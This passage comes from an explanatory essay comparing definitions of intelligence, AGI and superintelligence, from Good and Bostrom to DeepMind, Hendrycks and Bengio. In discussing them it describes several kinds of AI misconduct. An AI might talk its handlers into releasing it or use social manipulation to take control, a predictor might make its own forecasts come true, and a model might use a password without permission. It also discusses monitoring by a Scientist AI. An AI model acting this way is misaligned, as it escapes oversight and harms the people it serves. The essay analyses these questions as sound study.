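The oracle, like the aimless predictor, has a score only on the any-goal reading, which is a strong objection to the own-goal reading. Sutton, who thinks having a goal is essential to intelligence, would have to say that the oracle isn't intelligent even if it could explain how to cure every disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer a compromise by dividing intelligence into prediction and steering. The oracle would have only prediction. Some researchers want to build AI with no goals of its own because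 they think it would be safer.

Whether an answer is "useful" depends on somebody's goals. If a villager asks how to stop a flood, a lecture on the chemistry of water could be entirely accurate without helping. To give a useful answer, the oracle has to work out what the villager wants, but it doesn't have to want the same thing.

### Chen's definition

Chen thinks prediction is a good start but isn't enough for intelligence. If two people both foresee rain and only one takes an umbrella, a definition based only on prediction ranks them equally. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". By this definition, neither a weather-forecasting system nor a predictor without goals is intelligent.

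Chen calls the ability to benefit "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions and judging how good a situation is. In one example, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. The second person is more intelligent, although both made the same prediction.

Requiring a benefit brings goals back into the definition, because nothing can benefit a system that values no outcome over another. Chen accepts this and says that intelligent subjects must be motivated to gain benefits. But the definition puts almost no limit on what they may value. Chen says that wanting marshmallows makes it intelligent to pursue them, and that people can act intelligently while harming themselves for their family, religion or country. By the same reasoning, a machine that values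 paperclips benefits from having more of them. The definition is therefore a version of the own-goal reading in which success counts only if it comes from accurate predictions rather than luck.

In Chen's proposed test, a laundry robot would predict when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and the examiner would measure how wet the clothes were at the end. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the examiner decides what counts as success, so a robot that preferred damp clothes would fail however well it achieved its own goal.

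Chen also concludes that the AI agents in commercial use don't yet count as intelligent, partly because they lack "spontaneous prediction", the ability to imagine the results of possible actions without an outside trigger. That claim is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by experimenting, although a person still had to start each game.

### Choi's definition

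Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure called intelligence density, which leaves goals out:

intelligence density = log N ÷ C

N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that don't help predict one another. C is the length of a complete description of the system. The measure is closely related to compression, because a system that has a short description but can produce many independent outputs has in effect compressed them.

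For example, a multiplication table for single digits contains 100 answers. Choi estimates that it takes 700 bits, which gives a density of about 0.01. Extending the table to two-digit numbers adds thousands of answers but makes it 100 times as long, so its density falls to about 0.0002. A program that combines the small table with rules for carrying takes only about 800 bits and can multiply numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and rises as the numbers get longer. Choi says the program knows multiplication, whereas the tables have only memorized it.

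Choi answers the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the measure captures the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, so it doesn't need to specify them. This is reasonable, since a program that multiplies well can help people with very different goals. However, goals reappear in Choi's account in two places.

The first is in the rule that a system repeats as it works. The rule includes a check for whether "the goal has been reached", which determines when the system stops. In multiplication by repeated addition, the check is only whether a counter has reached the right value. Such a check is much less than a final goal, because a program can stop at the right moment without caring about the answer.

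The second is in deciding which answers are correct. The formula counts different outputs, whether they are right or wrong, and Choi acknowledges that a truly random source would technically meet the criterion for knowing. Choi excludes it by appealing to correctness, which is always relative to a subject that someone has specified. A string of random digits is a bad answer to a multiplication problem but might be a good way to pick lottery numbers.

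### Whether a predictor has goals

A language model's training loss is a standard of success, because engineers use it to decide how to adjust the model. Patel suggested in his interview with Sutton that the loss is the model's goal, but a standard of success can be outside the system, like the performance measures in Russell and Norvig's textbook. For example, a watchmaker can adjust a watch until it keeps good time without giving it a desire to be accurate.

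Unlike an aimless predictor, a system whose final goal was accuracy would have reasons to influence the events it predicts. Suppose it publishes forecasts about banks, and a confident forecast that a bank will fail would cause a panic and bring the bank down. The system would have a reason to publish that forecast because doing so would make it come true. It might also have a reason to keep the world uneventful, since an uneventful world is very easy to predict.

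Training on existing text gives a model no practice at making its predictions come true, because its predictions can't change the text. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has accuracy as a final goal. It doesn't prove that the model has no goals either, since a model could acquire some while learning to predict. Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. Huang and colleagues excluded these further-trained models because they no longer work as general predictors of text. A conclusion about pure predictors may therefore not apply to the chatbots and agents that people use.

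Even if a predictor has no goals, someone has to decide what is worth predicting. Suppose the daily record for a dam contains 1,000 readings from a water gauge and one entry saying whether the dam held. If the dam fails on one day in 1,000, predicting that entry perfectly would save only about 0.01 bits a day on average. Predicting each gauge reading better by 0.01 bits would save 10 bits a day. Anyone living below the dam would prefer the first improvement, but the second is about 1,000 times as good when measured by compression.

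Whoever chooses the record therefore influences which predictor looks most intelligent. Hutter chose an encyclopedia, and Huang and colleagues chose texts that matched the abilities they wanted to study. Even an average over every possible record, like Legg and Hutter's average over environments, would still depend on the choice of reference machine. These choices reflect what the people making them care about and don't give the predictor any goals. A definition based on prediction can be goal-free in this sense, even though anyone who applies it has to decide what matters.

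### What becomes of the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is about agents that have final goals, so the aimless predictor doesn't refute it. On Bostrom's graph, the predictor would have a position on the intelligence axis but none on the goal axis.

A system that could predict everything anyone could predict and still want nothing would be a problem for the view that great intelligence is enough to produce good goals, because its goals would have to come from something other than its intelligence. A critic of this argument could reply, as Heylighen might, that such a system is impossible because a finite mind needs values to know what to ignore. Or the critic could say that the system lacks some understanding, since it might know exactly what people would say about the value of a planet without seeing that a planet is valuable. A definition based only on prediction can't count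 this as a lack of intelligence unless it leads to worse predictions.

Showing that intelligence can exist without goals does not show that it can be combined with every goal. The two agents in the paperclip factory suggest how the combination might work, since they could use the same predictor to pursue different goals. Armstrong similarly proposes connecting an Oracle to an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

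However, an agent needs more than good forecasts. Suppose a town's records show that people carrying umbrellas get wet more often than people without them, because people carry umbrellas mainly when it rains. A predictor could use umbrellas to forecast wet coats, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know whether it would keep them drier. An agent also has to think of good actions, which Chen treats as a separate ability from prediction.

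Defining intelligence as prediction therefore makes the thesis easier to satisfy and less alarming. A machine that could predict everything but was very bad at planning would count as highly intelligent, so giving it a crude desire for paperclips would produce one of Bostrom's combinations of intelligence and goals. In the invented world of the crystals, some large crystals might predict superbly and want paperclips, even if every crystal that could plan well wanted gardens. The thesis would then be true of intelligence as prediction, but the villagers would have little to fear from the crystals that wanted paperclips, because those crystals could not plan well.

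## AGI definitions that separate ability from autonomy

Definitions of AGI differ over whether a system would qualify if it could do almost any mental work but did nothing until a person asked. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes two early definitions. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, described systems "usable" wherever people would otherwise need human intelligence, a description that could fit a tool. By contrast, a later book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin required "autonomous self-control". In this debate "autonomy" usually means acting without human direction, whereas some philosophers use the word to mean choosing one's own ends.

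### The Levels of AGI framework

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known framework that separates ability from autonomy. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rates a system's ability on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

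| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Paying people online to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
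| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The imagined chess program would join Stockfish at the highest level for narrow systems. A general system's rating depends on the standard it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 wrote short essays and simple code competently but were weaker at mathematics and facts, so Morris and colleagues rated them only as "Emerging AGI".

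Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for their framework. They leave open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, although they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. A system that had mastered law, accounting and medicine but nothing else would not fit well into either column of the table.

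One of the framework's six principles is to judge capabilities, not processes. An AGI doesn't have to think as humans do or be conscious, as long as it can do the tasks. The paperclip maximizer and the reviser have the same capabilities but arrive at their final goals differently, so both would be superintelligences at the same level under the framework.

Morris and colleagues warn that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong skills in ethical reasoning. But they treat ethical reasoning as a skill, and the maximizer could have that skill too.

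### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues measure autonomy on its own scale, according to how people and the system divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Ability that would probably make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | – |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and hands over routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
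| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. The owner of a fully self-driving car might switch the system off because they enjoy driving. Similarly, a hospital could let an Expert AGI give an opinion only when a doctor asked for one.

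The scale doesn't measure where a system's goals come from. A Level 5 assistant could run a person's finances for years without supervision and still serve goals that the person chose. Morris and colleagues also assume that a Level 5 system acts in line with what people want and consults them when it should. A paperclip maximizer that had escaped from its owners would act without human direction, but it wouldn't be a Level 5 agent in their sense, because they are describing autonomy that people grant.

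### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, returned to the question of what to test. They list ten faculties that they think a highly capable and general system needs. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The team proposes giving unseen tasks for each faculty to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

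Executive functions include "goal setting and maintenance", which Burnell and colleagues describe as the ability to set and maintain goals that organize and direct action. The description doesn't require the goals to be final or worth having. The maximizer constantly sets itself goals, such as securing a supply of wire by Friday, and keeps to them. An examiner who measured "maintenance" by persistence could even mark the reviser down for giving up paperclips.

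Burnell and colleagues leave a system's "propensities" out of the ten faculties. Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values. They consider propensities critical to deployment decisions, but because their framework treats these separately, a system can have an excellent cognitive profile and terrible values, much as it can on Bostrom's two axes.

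### Autonomy in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, which is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose a machine can translate any document and do thousands of other office jobs better than professionals, but stops after each job until someone gives it another. It could reach a high level in DeepMind's framework, but it wouldn't meet the Charter's definition because it isn't highly autonomous.

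OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify what kind of autonomy it means. A bookkeeper who works without supervision is highly autonomous in one sense, even though the employer decides what the books are for. This is probably the sense OpenAI intended, since economically valuable work is usually work somebody else wants done. If so, the Charter requires independence in choosing means but not in choosing final goals.

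Morris and colleagues object to the Charter's economic measure, not to its mention of autonomy. They point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value, and that a capable system might earn nothing because of legal or social obstacles.

Other organizations define AGI without the word "autonomous". *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 definition of AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The research organization RAND adopted a definition similar to the Charter's, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) explains that RAND's version emphasizes measurable performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit".

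The choice of definition can have financial consequences. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits, a threshold that doesn't directly measure ability or autonomy. A company could earn that much from a popular product that isn't generally intelligent, or build a generally intelligent one and earn less.

### The score for a well-educated adult

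*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out both autonomy and economic value. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The paper measures these across ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each domain is worth 10% of an overall score, and 100% signifies AGI.

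Their results, published in October 2025, cover two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
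| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this memory failure to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. They warn that the total score can hide such a weakness, since a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would still be severely limited. They also acknowledge that the weight given to each ability is a choice.

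None of the listed abilities involves setting goals or judging whether a goal is worth having. The closest is planning, defined as devising a sequence of actions "to achieve a specific goal". In the example, the test-taker must fit three European cities into a 14-day trip, using only the available direct flights and meeting a friend in Bucharest on certain days. The test-taker doesn't decide whether the trip is a good idea. Planning is worth only 1% of the total score, so a system that couldn't plan at all could in principle score 99%.

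The test for another ability, adaptation, requires the system to work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on its answers. The examiner has already chosen what counts as success, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The test for theory of mind, which also falls under reasoning, measures whether the system understands what other people believe, not whether it shares their concerns.

The aimless predictor could do well on many of these tests if its predictions of a well-educated adult's answers counted as its own. The maximizer and the reviser could both reach 100%.

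Hendrycks and colleagues give autonomous systems separate names from AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its own existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out all the work of AI research without human input. They say some strategically important types of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it. A self-sustaining system might therefore be worse than an educated adult at many things.

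### How the verdict depends on the definition

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), Aguilera Briones examines what happens when people apply different definitions of AGI to the same systems. The test case is the claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence is from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts don't apply to the latest models.

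A definition that requires only better performance on a chosen set of tasks can support the claim, if people accept those tasks. Under the Charter's definition, the claim can't be clearly settled without evidence that AI has broadly replaced human labour. DeepMind's framework places the systems at "Emerging", well below the level that matches most older ideas of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't support the claim, because a system must match the adult in every domain, including memory. Chollet's definition didn't support it either on the 2025 ARC results, though scores have since risen sharply.

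The first definition and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition can give opposite verdicts even when both compare AI with a well-educated adult. Being better than a doctor at chess, spelling and arithmetic doesn't show that someone matches the doctor overall. Aguilera Briones argues that people who claim AI matches a well-educated adult often rely on the easier comparison, on particular tasks, without saying so.

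The paper also rates how clearly each definition states whether AGI must set its own goals. A definition that excludes autonomy can score as highly as one that requires it, and only vagueness lowers the score. DeepMind's framework gets the top mark because it puts autonomy on a separate scale. The definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Chollet get a middle mark because readers can infer that neither requires autonomy, but neither explicitly states whether work done on request is enough.

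The Charter's definition also gets a middle mark. It includes the words "highly autonomous", but a judge can't tell from them whether the unsupervised bookkeeper is autonomous enough or whether a system must also choose what to work on. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and assigned all the marks without independent checks, and says that others still need to test the method.

### Aguirre's three properties

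The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He suggests reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence". He thinks the danger comes mainly from systems that combine high levels of all three properties. He argues against building such systems and in favour of "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties.

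The paperclip maximizer threatens everyone only if it combines generality, autonomy and high intelligence. Without generality, it might run a factory very well but not know how to deal with the police. Without autonomy, it would wait for instructions after each batch. Without much intelligence, it would try to take over the world's steel supply and fail.

Aguirre's classification doesn't depend on a system's final goal. A highly autonomous, general and intelligent machine whose goal was to cure diseases would belong to the same category as the maximizer. This is practical for regulators, because they can check whether a machine acts without supervision more easily than they can determine its final goal. It also means the Charter and Aguirre agree on much of what AGI is but disagree about whether to build it.

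### Understanding without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions available to a system. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence but have as little of the other two as possible.

The Scientist AI would have two main parts, one that generates theories that could explain the available observations and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty, so if two theories fit the evidence equally well, the answer should reflect both instead of confidently picking one. The system is meant to explain the world, not to please the person asking or imitate what people would say.

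Bengio and co-authors suggest using the Scientist AI to help human researchers and to check the actions of other AI agents. For example, if an agent tries to change the settings of a power station, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that this would cause serious harm, and a simple program blocks the change if the estimate is above 1 in 10,000. The Scientist AI doesn't need the goal of preventing blackouts. However, its users have to specify what counts as serious harm and how much risk is acceptable, so the goals come from them.

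This is close to an engineering plan for the aimless predictor. One objection is that broad ability may require goal-directed behaviour. A scientist, for example, has to choose which experiment to run next, give up on dead ends and keep a project going for months. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks. They also suggest that a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can. If they are right, a system without executive functions could understand a great deal but wouldn't be fully general.

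One reply is that a system can produce a plan without pursuing it. Navigation software finds the quickest route to the airport without trying to get there. Similarly, a Scientist AI could rank 100 possible experiments by how much each is expected to reveal, and a person could decide which to run. This works well for a single decision, but a long project may need thousands of decisions, each depending on earlier results. Having a person approve every step slows the project down, but without that approval the system is acting much like an agent.

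The objection suggests that a system without agency could be slower or less useful than one with it, but it doesn't show that understanding requires final goals. If so, companies would have a reason to connect the Scientist AI to something that acts on its answers. Armstrong's combination of an Oracle and a paperclip-making AI shows what could go wrong. The system's safety depends on how people use it as well as on how they build it.

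### Staying within an authorized scope

An ability score doesn't show whether a system does only what people have authorized it to do. Suppose a company asks a model to repair its website, and the model speeds up the work by using a password without permission. The same model could do well in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. Staying within what is authorized is a propensity in Burnell and colleagues' terms.

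A model that exceeds its authority hasn't necessarily chosen a new final goal either. It may just be too independent in choosing the means to the goal it was assigned. A roofer who climbs through a neighbour's window to reach a broken tile has gone beyond what the customer authorized, but is still trying to mend the customer's roof. Bostrom's maximizer is an extreme case, since it may be pursuing the goal its programmers gave it.

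### The OECD's change of wording

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has also changed how its definition of AI describes the source of a system's goals. In 2019 it defined an AI system as one that produces certain outputs for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 it replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". Both versions mention autonomy in a separate sentence, as something that varies between systems.

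The new wording covers systems whose objectives nobody wrote down. A program that plans deliveries may have an explicit instruction to minimize driving time. A system that learns from examples may acquire an objective that its developers never stated, like the system that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened. "Implicit" describes that objective better than "human-defined" does.

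Read strictly, the 2019 wording would cover the paperclip maximizer, because its programmers defined its goal, even if they defined it badly. It might not cover the reviser once that system had replaced its original goal with one of its own. The 2023 wording covers both, because it doesn't restrict what the objectives may be, and a system can have an implicit objective without choosing it or considering whether it is worth having.

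## General wisdom and social skill in definitions of superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with ordinary or skilled people, while definitions of superintelligence usually compare it with the best human minds. In a widely quoted 1997 definition, Nick Bostrom included "general wisdom" and "social skills" among the fields in which a superintelligence would surpass the best humans. In everyday speech, a wise person knows what is worth wanting as well as how to get it, so "general wisdom" is a surprising choice given that Bostrom later imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. His use of these words over the next 17 years is the best evidence of what he meant.

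### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early definition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

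Good's definition doesn't mention wisdom, so it covers only the parts of wisdom that are intellectual activities. These clearly include writing moral philosophy and working out whether a friend should change careers. Being content with a modest salary may also be part of wisdom, but it is hardly an intellectual activity. Social skill is also only partly intellectual, since it involves liking colleagues as well as understanding why they have quarrelled.

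Good treated a machine's willingness to help as separate from its intelligence. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He wouldn't have needed this condition if he had thought surpassing people at every intellectual activity would make a machine docile. In 1959 he had already written that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

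### Bostrom's list

In a draft dated 10 December, Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in nearly all fields, "including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". The later version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), keeps this definition. It adds that a superintelligence may or may not be conscious, and that companies and the scientific community don't qualify because they aren't intellects and do many things much worse than one person can. Bostrom's example is that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

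Bostrom doesn't explain what he means by wisdom or social skill in the 1998 paper, and his argument doesn't depend on either. He estimates that matching the human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, projects when computers will be that fast, and discusses how programmers might imitate how the brain learns. He probably included the list mainly to stop readers from picturing a superintelligence as a very fast calculator.

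Speed alone wouldn't satisfy the full definition. Bostrom uses the term "weak superintelligence" for a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain that runs much faster. In a 2005 postscript, he gives the example of an upload, a computer copy of someone's brain. Suppose a company uploaded a brilliant but foolish engineer and ran the copy a thousand times faster. The copy could do 20 years of thinking in about a week, but it would start out as foolish as the engineer and might spend the week on foolish plans. It would still be a weak superintelligence, even if many people were wiser than it.

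Bostrom discusses motives separately from his definition of superintelligence. He calls it a "contentious topic" whether programmers could arrange a superintelligence's motivation to guarantee that it would be obedient, or at least harmless. His definition includes general wisdom, so if general wisdom ensured harmlessness, a superintelligence would be harmless by definition and the question of harmlessness would already be settled.

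### Wisdom and paperclips in the same paper

The same list appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the 2003 paper in which Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximizer. His definition implies that the machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories has more general wisdom than any human. Either he overlooked this tension, or he meant a kind of wisdom that such a machine could have.

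The paper's discussion of ethics supports the second explanation. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could surpass people at ethics "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If an ethical question has a correct answer that can be reached by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would answer it more accurately than people could. He expects the same for policy and long-term planning.

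He also suggests ways to use this ability. For example, a government unsure whether to flood a valley for a reservoir could ask a superintelligence what would happen and how people would judge the result if they were more intelligent, had better memories and had thought about it for a very long time. A superintelligence could also work out what people meant by a badly worded request, which would reduce the danger that it follows the wording literally and produces a result they didn't want.

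Most people would call someone who could do all this wise, but answering a question about what is right doesn't require caring about the answer. Bostrom separates the two in the paper's abstract. He says that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. He considers the choice of its top-level goal of the utmost importance and recommends "philanthropic values".

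People could use the machine's wisdom only if it was willing to share it honestly, so Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to help applies here too. A paperclip maximizer asked about the reservoir might know exactly what the villagers would think after long reflection and still recommend flooding the valley, because the dam would power its factories.

The words "to the extent that" also limit Bostrom's claim. If part of ethics is caring about people rather than reaching correct conclusions, he hasn't said that a superintelligence would be better at that part.

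### How the list disappeared

In 2009 the website Edge asked thinkers what would change everything. In his answer, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that by "intelligence" he meant the full range of cognitive capacities, "including not just book-smarts but also creativity, social intuition, wisdom, etc." He then defined a superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". This definition no longer listed specific capacities, but it still included wisdom through his explanation of "intelligence".

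Bostrom also uses the word less technically in the essay, writing that perhaps the "smartest and wisest thing" humanity could do would be to make itself smarter and wiser. Here "wisest" seems to include choosing well what to work on, which is closer to the everyday meaning. But he doesn't say how being wise differs from being smart, and a wise choice could still be a choice of means.

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, contains at least two definitions without the list. In one, which the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In the other, superintelligences greatly outperform the best current human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks quotes the second in a lecture (Wilks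 2019) and says that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that Bostrom needs the phrase "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

The two versions treat wisdom differently. "Virtually all domains of interest" still covers wisdom if it is a form of cognitive performance, since people are interested in it. "Many very general cognitive domains" is weaker. If there were 20 such domains, a machine that far outperformed everyone in 17 of them, but not in wisdom, humour or music, could reasonably be called a superintelligence under this wording. It would not qualify under the 1997 definition, which explicitly includes wisdom.

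The change doesn't show that Bostrom stopped expecting a superintelligence to be wise, because his 2009 essay had already left the list out of the definition of superintelligence while counting wisdom as part of intelligence. He may have left the list out of the new wording to shorten the definition, or to match his 2012 account of intelligence as roughly skill at instrumental reasoning. The second explanation would matter more for the orthogonality thesis, but the two definitions in the book fit either.

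### Social skill as manipulation

The meaning of "social skills" is clearer because Bostrom repeatedly describes what a superintelligence could do with them. In the 2003 paper, he imagines one confined to an isolated computer and able to communicate only by text, and he thinks it might persuade its handlers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cites Yudkowsky's "AI Box Experiment", in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. A game between volunteers isn't much like guarding a real machine, but if a human can succeed at it, a far better persuader presumably could too.

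The 2009 essay lists "persuading and manipulating" among the things at which a superintelligence would be extremely effective, along with making plans and solving philosophical problems. A 2014 chapter describes six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage people to act as it wished.

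The summary adds that an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills. People with poor social skills usually improve by spending time with others and coming to understand how they feel. Bostrom's AI could instead become very persuasive without enjoying people's company, by studying which messages change people's minds and engineering a system that writes them.

Social skill in this sense is the ability to get people to do what the agent wants, whatever that is. A good nurse and a fraudster may both know exactly what to say to a frightened patient, but the nurse uses this knowledge to calm the patient and the fraudster to get the patient's savings.

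Bostrom's "social skills" evidently don't require treating people well, since he uses the ability to manipulate people as an example of what a superintelligence would be good at. Fletcher and Vu Khan connect interpersonal intelligence, one of the psychologist Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences, with the ability to persuade people, but also with caring for them, treating them with dignity and avoiding manipulation. If "social skills" had this meaning in Bostrom's definition, the fraudster's success would count against him, and a machine that tricked its handlers would have shown a lack of social skill.

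Fletcher and Vu Khan also describe something close to a thick conception of wisdom. Judges in England and Wales swear to "do right to all manner of people" according to law, "without fear or favour". Fletcher and Vu Khan argue that this oath requires judges to reflect on their motives and to justify their decisions morally as well as legally, and that an AI would need comparable abilities to count as equally capable. A paperclip maximizer could write excellent judgments and identify its own bias towards paperclips more accurately than any judge. But it wouldn't try to set that bias aside unless doing so led to more paperclips.

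None of this proves that Bostrom used "general wisdom" as narrowly as "social skills", since a writer can use one item in a list narrowly and another broadly. Wisdom isn't among the six superpowers, but that may not show much, because the list only covers abilities that would help an AI take over the world. A superintelligence could have others.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver on the way to the airport predicts that a traffic light is about to change, and steers by choosing turns that lead to the terminal. Yudkowsky and Soares call a mind superintelligent if it is much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem.

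Prediction and steering relate to goals differently. Two people who are very good at predicting traffic will make similar predictions, because they are predicting the same traffic. If they are also very good at steering, they may still end up in different places, since one may want to reach the airport and the other the hospital. Getting better at steering makes each more likely to arrive, but no more likely to choose the other's destination.

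Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to list social skill separately, because it combines prediction and steering. A diplomat predicts how a minister will respond to each of three offers and makes the one most likely to lead to a signature. Manipulating someone and comforting someone work the same way. Steering covers all of these, whether the reason for influencing someone is good or bad.

Prediction and steering also cover part of wisdom. Foreseeing that a hasty marriage will end badly is prediction, and arranging one's life to avoid it is steering. Working out whether marriage would make someone happy also takes only these two abilities. Asking whether happiness is worth pursuing is harder to fit into this scheme because, as in Simon's account of reason, we can use prediction and steering to test an aim only against some further aim. An agent that revises its goals therefore fits the scheme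 only if it already has a final goal about what its goals should be.

The definition therefore includes goals without limiting what they can be. It covers almost every steering problem, not just those an agent cares about, so it fits the any-goal reading, which measures success across many goals set from outside. The paperclip maximizer qualifies as a superintelligence if it could steer towards a cure for malaria, even though it doesn't want to. The aimless predictor doesn't qualify because it never steers.

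### Other definitions since 2025

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. As Fletcher and Vu Khan point out, in 2023 the same organization had asked only for a pause on giant AI experiments. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Good's definition, which also doesn't mention the machine's goals. The ban would apply regardless of those goals, as does Aguirre's case against building autonomous general intelligence.

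Microsoft takes a different approach with "humanist superintelligence". According to Fletcher and Vu Khan, Microsoft sees AGI as a step towards a technology that far exceeds human performance but remains "in service of people". This limits the goals, since a machine that served only paperclip production wouldn't qualify, however capable it was. But the limit comes from the word "humanist", which would be unnecessary if every superintelligence had to serve people.

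The table shows what each definition mentions.

| Definition | Wisdom | Social skill | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No | No | No |
| Bostrom, 1997 to 2003 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bostrom, 2009 | In his explanation of "intelligence" | In his explanation of "intelligence" | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 (both versions) | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No | No | Yes, any chosen outcome |
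| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | No | No | No |
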